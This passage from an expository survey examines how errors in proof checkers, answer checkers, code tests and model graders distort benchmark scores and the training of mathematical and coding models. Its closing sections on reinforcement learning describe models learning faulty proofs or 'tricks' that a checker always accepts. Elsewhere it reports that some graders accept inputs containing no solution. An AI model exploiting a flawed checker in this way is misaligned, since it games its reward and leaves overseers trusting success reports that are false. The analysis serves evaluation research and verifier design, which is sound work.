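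Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were least accurate when grading their own proofs. For o3, accuracy fell to 76.9%. A model that makes a mistake while writing a proof may well make it again while checking. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested separately for favouritism by comparing grades on university-level proofs that human experts had judged equal in quality. Graders hardly favoured their own model family, and their leniency varied much more between areas of mathematics.

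MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions, had the official jury grade AI solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it used a partly automatic process that included a panel of models, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Panels of models help less than their size suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Grayzel's majority vote of three models didn't beat the best single model on the main test sample.

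### Choosing between a correct proof and an altered one

Another way to test a grader is to show it a correct proof and a faulty one and ask which is correct. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 such pairs, built from miniF2F problems. The proofs are written in Lean, but the graders had to judge them without running it. The benchmark was meant to find models that could reward partial progress, which Lean cannot do because it only accepts or rejects a proof.

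Claude Opus 4.5 produced the faulty versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. It changed one detail of a correct proof, added misleading comments to a failed proof, wrote Python code in place of a Lean proof, deliberately made a typical error, or wrote a long and elaborate proof that didn't work. Lean confirmed that the correct proofs passed and the faulty ones failed, except for the Python answers, which are not Lean code.

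Each grader saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scored a point only if it chose the correct proof both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first proof would score zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%. If it recognized the faulty proof in some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, it recognized the faulty proof in about 46% of all pairs. The next best model scored 45.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.7%.

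In a second test, the graders scored each proof separately and succeeded on a pair only if the correct proof got the higher score, so ties counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 70.1% of the pairs. Random scoring without ties would succeed on 50%, but a grader that often gives both proofs in a pair the same score can fall below that.

The best of the models trained to write Lean proofs scored 24.4% on the two-order test, about what random guessing would give. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training on correct proofs teaches a model to write proofs but not to find errors in them. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 need some caution because it wrote the faulty proofs.

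### Final answers

For problems with a short answer, the checker extracts the answer from the model's text and compares it with a reference. The same answer can take many forms, so the checker can reject a correct one. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, the independent researcher Esther Xin (2026) found a way to measure these false rejections without having to judge which answers are correct. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, or writing 1/3 as 12/36. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error.

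The audit used 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that deliberately changed the answer to test for false acceptances. Applied to 4,990 reference answers, they produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, math-verify:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main reasons for the other verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up used with DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation; fractions and decimals |
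| Comparison as text, then as numbers, then by algebra | 87.3% | No verdict because the program could not read the answer |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93% of failures) |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%); symbols that mark a formula (23%) |

Xin found that most failures had simpler causes than the one earlier accounts had blamed, which was the difficulty of interpreting LaTeX, the notation most mathematicians use to type formulas. For example, a checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it. The second checker in the table never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read.

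The low figure of 53.8% doesn't mean that this setting rejects 46% of models' correct answers, because models add full stops and line breaks less often than the audit did. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets. Without the 2,000 reference answers that were artificial, the percentages ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

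Error rates can be lower on answers that models actually gave, but they still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A stronger model can do much better. When Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare olympiad answers with a reference, it rejected eight of 525 correct answers (1.5%) and accepted one of 275 wrong ones (0.4%).

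Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. The second checker in the table treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller. Its overall false-acceptance rate of 16.0% for off-by-one answers depends entirely on how many of the test's correct numbers were 10,000 or more.

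Even a grader that compares final answers perfectly does not check the reasoning behind them. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Code

A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on other inputs. HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems on which Chen and colleagues tested their code-writing model in 2021, has this weakness. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding about 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k.

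A stricter suite can still be wrong. In a study of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. When the researchers inspected such cases, they found that only about half of the programs were wrong and that the extended tests had rejected acceptable code in the rest.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. An audit by Rajan (2026) (cited by Xin and by Gupta and Joshi) used a program to search for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. On R2E-Gym, a similar collection, it found one for at least 25.0% of tasks.

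These figures are the shares of tasks where a determined search can find a gap in the tests, not the shares of wrong patches that the tests accept. A task counts towards the 28.5% even if its test suite accepts only one of 1,000 wrong patches. The share of ordinary mistaken patches that pass could be much lower.

Tests can also reject valid solutions, for example by requiring a detail that isn't in the task description. The same audit used a language model to write new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the project's own correct patch. Adding tests therefore reduces false acceptances only if somebody also checks that known-correct solutions still pass.

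### Why some checkers mostly reject and others mostly accept

An answer checker accepts an output only if its rules establish a match with the reference answer. Wrong answers rarely match by accident, but correct ones can easily take a form the rules don't cover, so most of the checker's errors are false rejections. A model grading a proof rejects it only if it finds a fault, so it accepts a flawed proof when it misses the fault or fills in the gap itself. Code tests make both kinds of error, passing programs whose faults they don't trigger and failing valid programs when they require more than the task does.

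The details of a checker can reverse these tendencies. The answer checker that treated 10,000 and 10,001 as equal compared numbers too loosely. Naik and colleagues made lenient graders strict by changing their instructions. One trained grading model that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a set of rules, a test suite or a model.

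Some grading models also accept text that contains no solution. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, four models accepted short generic inputs between 6% and 81% of the time on average. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Measuring a grader's error rate on sincere attempts does not detect this weakness.

### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

The same grader can have a higher false-acceptance rate when it grades a stronger solver. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as graders with 15 models as solvers. Graders accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they caught fewer of the wrong solutions from stronger solvers. In another comparison, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the solver improved.

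*Variation in Verification* attributes the change to the kind of mistake each solver makes. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well but is wrong. Problem difficulty probably contributes too, because strong solvers fail mainly on hard problems, where the grader is also more likely to be mistaken. The grader described by Gupta and Joshi rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

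A rising false-acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the accepted solutions are wrong, because the solver may also be making fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak solver is right 30% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the grader rejects 5% of correct solutions from each. If the grader accepts 32% of the weak solver's wrong solutions and 83% of the strong solver's, then 44% of the solutions it accepts from the weak solver are wrong, compared with 18% from the strong one.

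During reinforcement learning, a model improves while its grader often stays fixed, so an error rate measured at the start may soon be out of date. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have not yet directly measured how much this increases the false acceptances that a model can exploit.

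## How far can misjudgements move a reported score?

If a model makes one attempt per problem, its expected score depends only on its true success rate and the harness's two error rates. With many attempts, the score also depends on whether the same errors recur. False rejections that vary from one attempt to the next have almost no effect on pass@k, but even very rare false acceptances can eventually get an unprovable theorem counted as solved. Two models can also swap ranks if the harness misjudges one more often than the other, as several public leaderboards show.

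### One attempt per problem

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The harness has a false-rejection rate a and a false-acceptance rate b, so it accepts a correct attempt with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability b. The expected score is

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If p is 50%, a is 21.1% (lean-gym's rate on human proofs) and b is zero, then q is 39.5%, which is 10.5 points too low. With the same harness, the score of a model with p = 10% would be only about two points too low, because the model produces fewer correct proofs that the harness could wrongly reject.

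When a grader makes both kinds of error, the errors partly cancel. Let p be the model's true rate of correct answers, a the share of correct answers the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. The score is exactly right when p = b/(a + b), too high when p is lower and too low when p is higher. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates the score of any model whose true rate is below 75%.

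When GPT-OSS-120B graded olympiad proofs, it rejected 11.1% of the correct proofs and accepted 18.2% of the incorrect ones. With these error rates, its pass rate is too high when fewer than 62% of the proofs are correct and too low when more than 62% are. In that test, the experts passed 34% of the proofs and the grader passed 42%. If 90% of the proofs had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, the grader would have passed only 82%.

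Rearranging the formula gives q = b + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often. If two models face the same error rates, the gap between their reported scores is J times the true gap. For this grader J is 0.71, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about seven. Apart from chance variation, the models' ranking stays the same as long as J is positive.

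### Working back to the true rate

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It converts the observed 39.5% back to the original 50%. It gives no answer when J is zero, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes. It can also give a negative answer if the observed rate is below b. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of review items are similar, replaces negative answers with zero.

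In practice an evaluator has to estimate a and b from attempts that people have already judged. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of attempts the checker scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts with human labels. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the uncertainty in a and b. Dividing by J² makes all three larger.

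In the example with a = 10% and b = 30%, suppose that p is 50%, the grader scores 1,000 attempts, and people have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. The expected raw score is 60%, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points, which excludes the true value of 50%. The corrected score would be 50% ± 5 points if a and b were known exactly, but it is 50% ± 10 points when they are estimated from the 200 labels. In simulations with these sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the raw interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of p, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

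An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the grader and estimate the success rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this, assuming an unlimited number of machine-graded attempts. If the grader makes both kinds of error equally often, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

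The correction also requires error rates for the attempts being scored. Since lean-gym's 21.1% error rate applies to human proofs, dividing the OpenAI model's score by 0.789 would not give its true success rate.

### Many attempts per problem

If misjudgements are independent, each attempt at a theorem passes with probability q, and at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table shows the result for a model that proves every theorem in half of its attempts, under two assumptions about the 21.1%:

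| Misjudgements | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Harness rejects each correct proof with probability 21.1% | 39.5% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Harness rejects every proof of 21.1% of the theorems | 39.5% | 78.6% | 78.9% |

If false rejections are independent across attempts, the model only needs more attempts for the same chance of a pass, about 27% more (1/0.789) on hard theorems. If the checker instead rejects every correct proof of certain theorems, the score is capped however many attempts the model makes. A single-attempt test can't distinguish the two cases, since both give a score of 39.5%.

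Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat false rejections as the lesser problem because a model can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. They acknowledge that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It could happen in Lean if every proof the model can find uses a tactic that the environment doesn't support or takes longer to check than the time limit allows.

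False acceptances accumulate over repeated attempts. If b, the probability of accepting an invalid proof, is 0.1%, an unprovable theorem has a 3.2% chance of passing within 32 attempts and a 99.97% chance within 8,192. An error rate that hardly affects pass@1 could therefore make pass@8192 meaningless.

DeepSeek's results suggest that real false acceptances don't behave this way, since its large prover left 27 miniF2F test problems unsolved after 8,192 attempts at each. If every wrong attempt had passed with an independent probability of 0.1%, the expected number of unsolved problems would have been less than one. The harness must have had a much lower false-acceptance rate on those problems, even though it ran a version of Lean with a known fault.

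### Why errors recur

Attempts at the same theorem share its statement, the surrounding definitions and the time limit, and they often use the same facts and tactics. Whatever made the harness reject one proof may well affect the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the correlation between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem was 0.53, although differences in difficulty may explain part of that correlation. At 0.53, eight verdicts provide about as much information on the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

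Model judges on the same panel also share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

Recurrence has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. For the same average rate, it makes false rejections more damaging to pass@k and false acceptances less so. Suppose that one unprovable theorem in 1,000 has a flaw that lets every attempt pass. The average false-acceptance rate on unprovable theorems is again 0.1%, but pass@k on them can never exceed 0.1%. (This holds for a model that doesn't learn from the verdicts.)

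Success rates also vary between problems, so putting an average success rate into the pass@k formula gives the wrong answer even with a perfect checker. On the 128 problems in Iyengar's sample of the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The correct calculation applies the formula to each problem's measured rate and then averages the results. It gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

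### Errors over many steps

An environment that checks one tactic at a time can reject a correct proof at any step. If it independently rejects 2% of correct tactics, it accepts a correct ten-tactic proof with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and a correct 30-tactic proof with probability 55%.

Tests on short proofs can therefore understate the problem. Yang and colleagues collected 217,776 tactics for 98,734 theorems in their Mathlib benchmark, an average of 2.2 per theorem. An environment that wrongly rejects 2% of tactics would reject only about 4% of correct proofs of that length. A prover that writes longer proofs would have many more of them rejected.

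Search can recover some of the loss. If two ten-tactic routes share no steps, at least one survives with probability 97%. If they share their first five tactics, the probability falls to 90%, because a rejection in the shared part blocks both. These figures assume the search would find both routes.

A search also creates more opportunities for false acceptances. OpenAI's searches could try up to 4,096 tactics each (512 states with eight tactics per state). If one wrong tactic in 100,000 made the environment close a goal by mistake, a search of that size would have a 4% chance of at least one such error. Many of these errors would not complete a proof, and rechecking finished proofs in a standalone file would catch most of the rest.

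### Picking one answer from many

A user who wants one proof or program has to choose among the attempts that pass, and some of them may be wrong. Iyengar derives the probability that a randomly chosen accepted attempt is correct, counting it as a failure if nothing passes:

[p(1 − a) / q] × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt is accepted. More attempts raise the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged. The formula assumes independent attempts at a single problem.

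Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the checker rejects 15% of correct attempts (a = 15%) and accepts 2% of incorrect ones (b = 2%). After 32 attempts, there is a 97% chance that the harness has accepted at least one, but only an 80% chance that the chosen attempt is correct. More attempts can't raise the second figure above 83%. A model that is right 85% of the time would do better with a single attempt and no checker.

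Stroebl and colleagues found this limit in real programs. They sampled at least 200 solutions from each model for every HumanEval task, used the original tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger test suite on the programs that passed. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

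Iyengar found that b itself *rises* with the model's ability, as it does for graders of written solutions. The two results are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes.

Extra attempts can even make results worse if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues added 1 for a correct program and subtracted 4 for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was then at most five for all four models they report, even with no penalty for computing time. The models produced passing programs for the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where false acceptances were more common.

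The problem is worst when correct solutions are rare, which is also when repeated sampling seems most useful. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that for some problems, 1% of samples or fewer are correct. At 1%, if a checker accepts every correct solution and only 1% of wrong ones, about half of the solutions it accepts will be wrong.

Taking a majority vote among several judges doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while the majority accepts 88% and 36%. If half of the answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 73% with one judge to 71% with the majority vote. Iyengar shows that this share falls whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. The real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on the science benchmark GPQA.

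Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar gap when they checked reasoning by hand. On AIME competition problems, pass@k based on automatic grading of final answers was much higher than the accuracy of the one solution that a reward model picked. The difference shrank when annotators rejected right answers with flawed reasoning, so the model had not produced a sound solution to many of the extra problems that pass@k counted as solved.

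### How two models can change places

Suppose a Lean environment has a namespace fault like lean-gym's. Model A proves 60% of theorems but usually writes short names, so the environment rejects 25% of its correct proofs. Model B proves 55% but writes full names, so the environment rejects only 5% of its correct proofs. If it accepts no incorrect proofs, A scores 45% and B scores 52%, which puts the weaker prover seven points ahead.

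Correcting both scores with the same average error rate makes this worse. With a = 15% for both, the estimates become 53% for A and 61% for B. Only correcting each score with its own model's error rate restores the right order, and measuring those rates requires labelled proofs from each model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large was the judge. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

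Even separate corrections did not settle the comparison, because J was so small for Gemma that the corrected difference had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. Fiedler concludes that with a judge this poor, an evaluator should weaken the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

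### What happened when leaderboards were rescored

Answer style changed a ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its mathematics test required models to end with a particular sentence, and the harness searched that sentence for the answer. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, an online discussion that ChuckMcSneed started, a maintainer confirmed that correct answers in any other format did not count. These were false rejections if the test was meant to measure mathematical ability. One could argue that it measured the ability to follow a format, since the prompt showed the expected one.

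The maintainers later replaced the checker with the math-verify library and rescored all 3,751 models on the 1,324 problems. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because they usually put answers in a box that the old checker could not read. If neither checker accepted wrong answers, the old one had rejected nearly two-thirds of the DeepSeek answers that the new one accepted. Some models rose by 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, although the top four stayed the same.

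Correcting false acceptances reordered the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted from the 30 leading agents, and rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The second-placed agent moved into first, although its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

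If we assume the stronger tests were always right, the formula gives the original tests' false-acceptance rate, b, for each agent. The leader's patches were wrong on 37.8% of tasks, and wrong patches that passed the original tests made up 16.6% of all tasks, so b was 44%. For the second agent, b was 35%. The agents' scores were only 1.4 points apart, so this difference in b was enough to reverse their ranking. But a language model wrote the stronger tests, and such tests can reject valid patches. Yu and colleagues tried to relax tests that were too specific, but any that remained would exaggerate the fall in scores.

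Small corrections can also change ranks when agents have similar scores. *UTBoost* (2025) identified only 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, but correcting them changed 11 of 45 rankings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting faulty Lean statements can raise or lower scores.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines another case, in which the harness often didn't run the grader. Agents in the benchmark changed flight bookings for simulated customers, and the grader ran only when an episode formally ended. One general-purpose agent often finished without triggering that ending, so the grader ran on 51% of its episodes, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. A specialized agent had 98% of its episodes graded and led by 13 points on tasks that involved the database. After Liu graded the missing episodes, the two agents tied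 overall, and 48 of 351 pairwise comparisons between runs reversed.

Dividing the general agent's recorded success rate of 30% by 51% would have overcorrected it to about 59%. The rate after grading was 43%, and the ungraded episodes were less often successful than the graded ones. Much of the rise from 30% to 43% came from tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the success rate rose from 28% to 33%.

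Rescoring can introduce new errors. Liu also regraded saved episodes from a related benchmark with its newer software. For four files, the software failed to recognize the mode the agent had worked in and rebuilt the test without some of the necessary tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them like any other result.

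## How does a wrong verdict change what reinforcement learning teaches?

Random errors in the verdicts weaken the training signal, but they don't change its direction as long as the checker accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors can change it. A model can learn to avoid a style of correct proof that the checker always rejects, or to write a kind of faulty proof that the checker always accepts. Error rates measured before training don't show whether this will happen.

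### How GRPO compares attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of attempts. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the core training algorithm of leading Lean provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2.

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share q of the attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each fail has −√(q/(1 − q)). If only one of 16 attempts passes, it gets +3.9 and each of the 15 fails gets −0.26. If 15 pass and one fails, the fail gets −3.9.

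A wrong verdict has the most influence when it makes one attempt stand out from its group. It also shifts the group's average, which changes the advantage of every other attempt.

### What random errors do

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on some other property of the attempt.

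Suppose all errors are random, with a false-rejection rate a and a false-acceptance rate b. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − a, and a wrong one earns b. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so the expected gap between a correct and a wrong attempt in the same group is

(1 − a) − b = J.

If J is positive, training makes correct attempts more common relative to wrong ones, although more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, as with a checker that decides by coin toss or accepts everything, training has no tendency to favour either. If J is negative, training favours wrong attempts. For example, a checker that rejects half of the correct attempts and accepts 60% of the wrong ones has J = −0.1.

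Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the model's true success rate p on one problem:

speed of improvement = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The equation assumes small updates, one kind of correct attempt and one kind of wrong attempt. It implies that with any positive J, the model eventually solves the problem every time, unless it never produces a correct attempt (p = 0), in which case it never improves. Errors therefore affect only how long learning takes. Progress is slow when success is rare. With a perfect checker, a model that proves a theorem half the time improves about 46 times as fast as one that proves it 2% of the time.

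The guarantee of eventual success assumes unlimited training and no penalty for changing the model. Many training programs penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so training settles where the penalty balances the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lower the success rate at which training settles, though it stays above the starting rate if J is positive. With such a penalty, longer training cannot make up for the errors.

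### Dividing by the standard deviation

J is the exact factor for versions of GRPO that only subtract the average. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Compared with a perfect checker, the gap between correct and wrong attempts is then multiplied by

J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q = b + Jp is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. This factor is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.

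If correct proofs are rare and the checker's only errors are false rejections, q is Jp. The standard deviation is about √(Jp), compared with √p for a perfect checker, so the factor is roughly J/√J = √J. With a false-rejection rate of 21.1%, J is 0.789 and √J is 0.89, so the signal is 11% weaker instead of 21%.

The effect of the same error rate changes as the model improves:

| True success rate | Signal left with 21.1% false rejections | Signal left with 1% false acceptances |
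|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 82% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 99% |

On a theorem that the model rarely proves, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong proofs does more damage than one that rejects 21.1% of correct proofs, even though the first checker has a much higher J (0.99 against 0.789). Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones 49 to 1, so accepting even 1% of them adds many false rewards. Once the model succeeds 95% of the time, false rejections matter more. About four-fifths of the attempts that the second checker rejects are then correct, and GRPO penalizes each of them heavily because most of the group passed.

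J alone therefore doesn't predict training time well. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. But if all the errors are false rejections, their equation implies that progress is about 1.4 times slower at a 2% success rate and 4.6 times slower at 95%.

These factors describe averages over large groups. The division rescales all the advantages in a group equally, so it cannot turn a helpful update into a harmful one, and a higher learning rate can offset part of the loss. Another problem with small groups is that many contain no reward at all.

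### A hard theorem with 16 attempts

If the model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 27.6% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of containing at least one correct proof. In the other 72.4% of groups, a perfect checker rejects every attempt and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

If the checker randomly rejects 21.1% of correct proofs, the probability that an attempt is both correct and rewarded is 0.02 × 0.789, or 1.58%. The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one rewarded correct proof falls to 22.5%. The team loses about a fifth of its useful groups, but could recover them by making 20 attempts per group instead of 16.

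*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loss on mathematics problems with short answers. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt in 50% of groups of eight. When two language models rechecked the answers, that share fell to 35%.

Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct proof and also 1% of the wrong ones. In a group of 16 attempts, it rewards an average of 0.32 correct attempts and 0.157 wrong ones, so about a third of the rewarded attempts are wrong. At least one attempt is rewarded in 38.4% of groups, and more than a quarter of those groups contain no correct proof. When a faulty proof is the only rewarded attempt in its group, it gets an advantage of +3.9.

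This is consistent with the conclusion that training moves in the right direction when J is positive, because each correct attempt is certain to pass and each wrong one has only a 1% chance. If the errors are random, a third of the rewards can be false without teaching the model any particular mistake, because the false rewards are spread over many different wrong proofs. If the model later writes something similar to a wrong proof that passed, it will probably fail, whereas the rewards for correct proofs accumulate.

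Some training methods give false acceptances more weight. Yan and colleagues resample a theorem when every attempt in a group fails, continue until an attempt passes or the program reaches a limit, and then make extra updates on theorems that needed resampling. This is sensible if every pass is a real proof. But if the formal statement is impossible to prove and the checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts, there is a 38% chance that it will accept at least one false proof in three rounds of 16 attempts, and that proof then gets the extra updates.

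### Why Lean's errors are rarely random

The calculations above assume that each verdict is an independent draw. Timeouts on a busy machine come closest to this, but most of Lean's other errors recur.

J can therefore differ from one theorem to the next. Suppose a harness rejects every correct proof of 21.1% of theorems and makes no other errors. J is then 0 on those theorems and 1 on the rest, which averages to 0.789. The model learns nothing directly from the affected theorems, however often training repeats them, and learns from the rest at full speed. It may still improve on the affected theorems by applying what it learned from the rest.

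The format of an answer can affect how strongly a checker's errors recur within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers from a small model. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53 overall, but it was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a checker rejects all eight correct answers because they share a format, larger groups don't help.

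However, when Xin recalculated the advantages with four rule-based checkers, switching from one checker to another changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Strongly correlated errors can thus have little effect on the updates if they are rare. But this comparison would miss any error that all four checkers make.

### Training only on accepted proofs

In expert iteration, which OpenAI used with lean-gym, the model learns only from the proofs that pass. A false rejection removes a correct proof from the next training set but doesn't directly penalize it, whereas GRPO would. The omission may matter little if another attempt at the same theorem passes. A false acceptance adds a faulty proof to the training set, and the model imitates it as closely as a correct one. If the team keeps proofs from earlier rounds, the faulty proof stays in the data until someone rechecks it.

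As a simplification, suppose the model makes many attempts at one theorem and then learns to reproduce the accepted ones in the same proportions. If the checker's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by (1 − a)/b. The odds improve whenever 1 − a is greater than b, which is again the condition that J is positive.

Systematic errors lead to a different result, even when they start at the same rate. The table follows the hard theorem through three rounds:

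| Errors | Correct at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing | 2% | 67% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% of wrong attempts use a trick that always passes | 2% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Same trick, and 21.1% of correct proofs fail at random | 2% | 62% | 56% | 50% |

The first two rows have the same initial error rate and the same results in the first round. After that, random errors almost disappear from the training set, because wrong attempts still fail 99% of the time. The trick passes every time, so its share never shrinks. In the third row, its share grows relative to that of correct proofs, because correct proofs sometimes fail.

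The error rates change during training. In the third row, J starts at 0.78, but after one round all the remaining wrong attempts use the trick, so the false-acceptance rate is 100% and J is −0.21. A team that measured J only before training would expect steady improvement.

Real expert iteration is less extreme. A team trains the model on many theorems at once, and the model doesn't copy its training data exactly. The training data often includes human proofs, which would slow the spread of the trick. The trick may also work for only a few theorems, or the model may never find it.

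### Errors a model can learn to avoid or trigger

GRPO changes the model more gradually, but it also favours whatever passes more often than the rest of the group. For example, lean-gym rejected proofs of the buffer theorem when they used the short name `read`. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are correct proofs with the short name, 10% are correct proofs with the full name `buffer.read`, and the rest are wrong. Only the full-name proofs pass, so they get an advantage of +3, while the correct short-name proofs get the same −0.33 as the wrong attempts. Training makes the full name more common, so the false-rejection rate falls from 75% towards zero.

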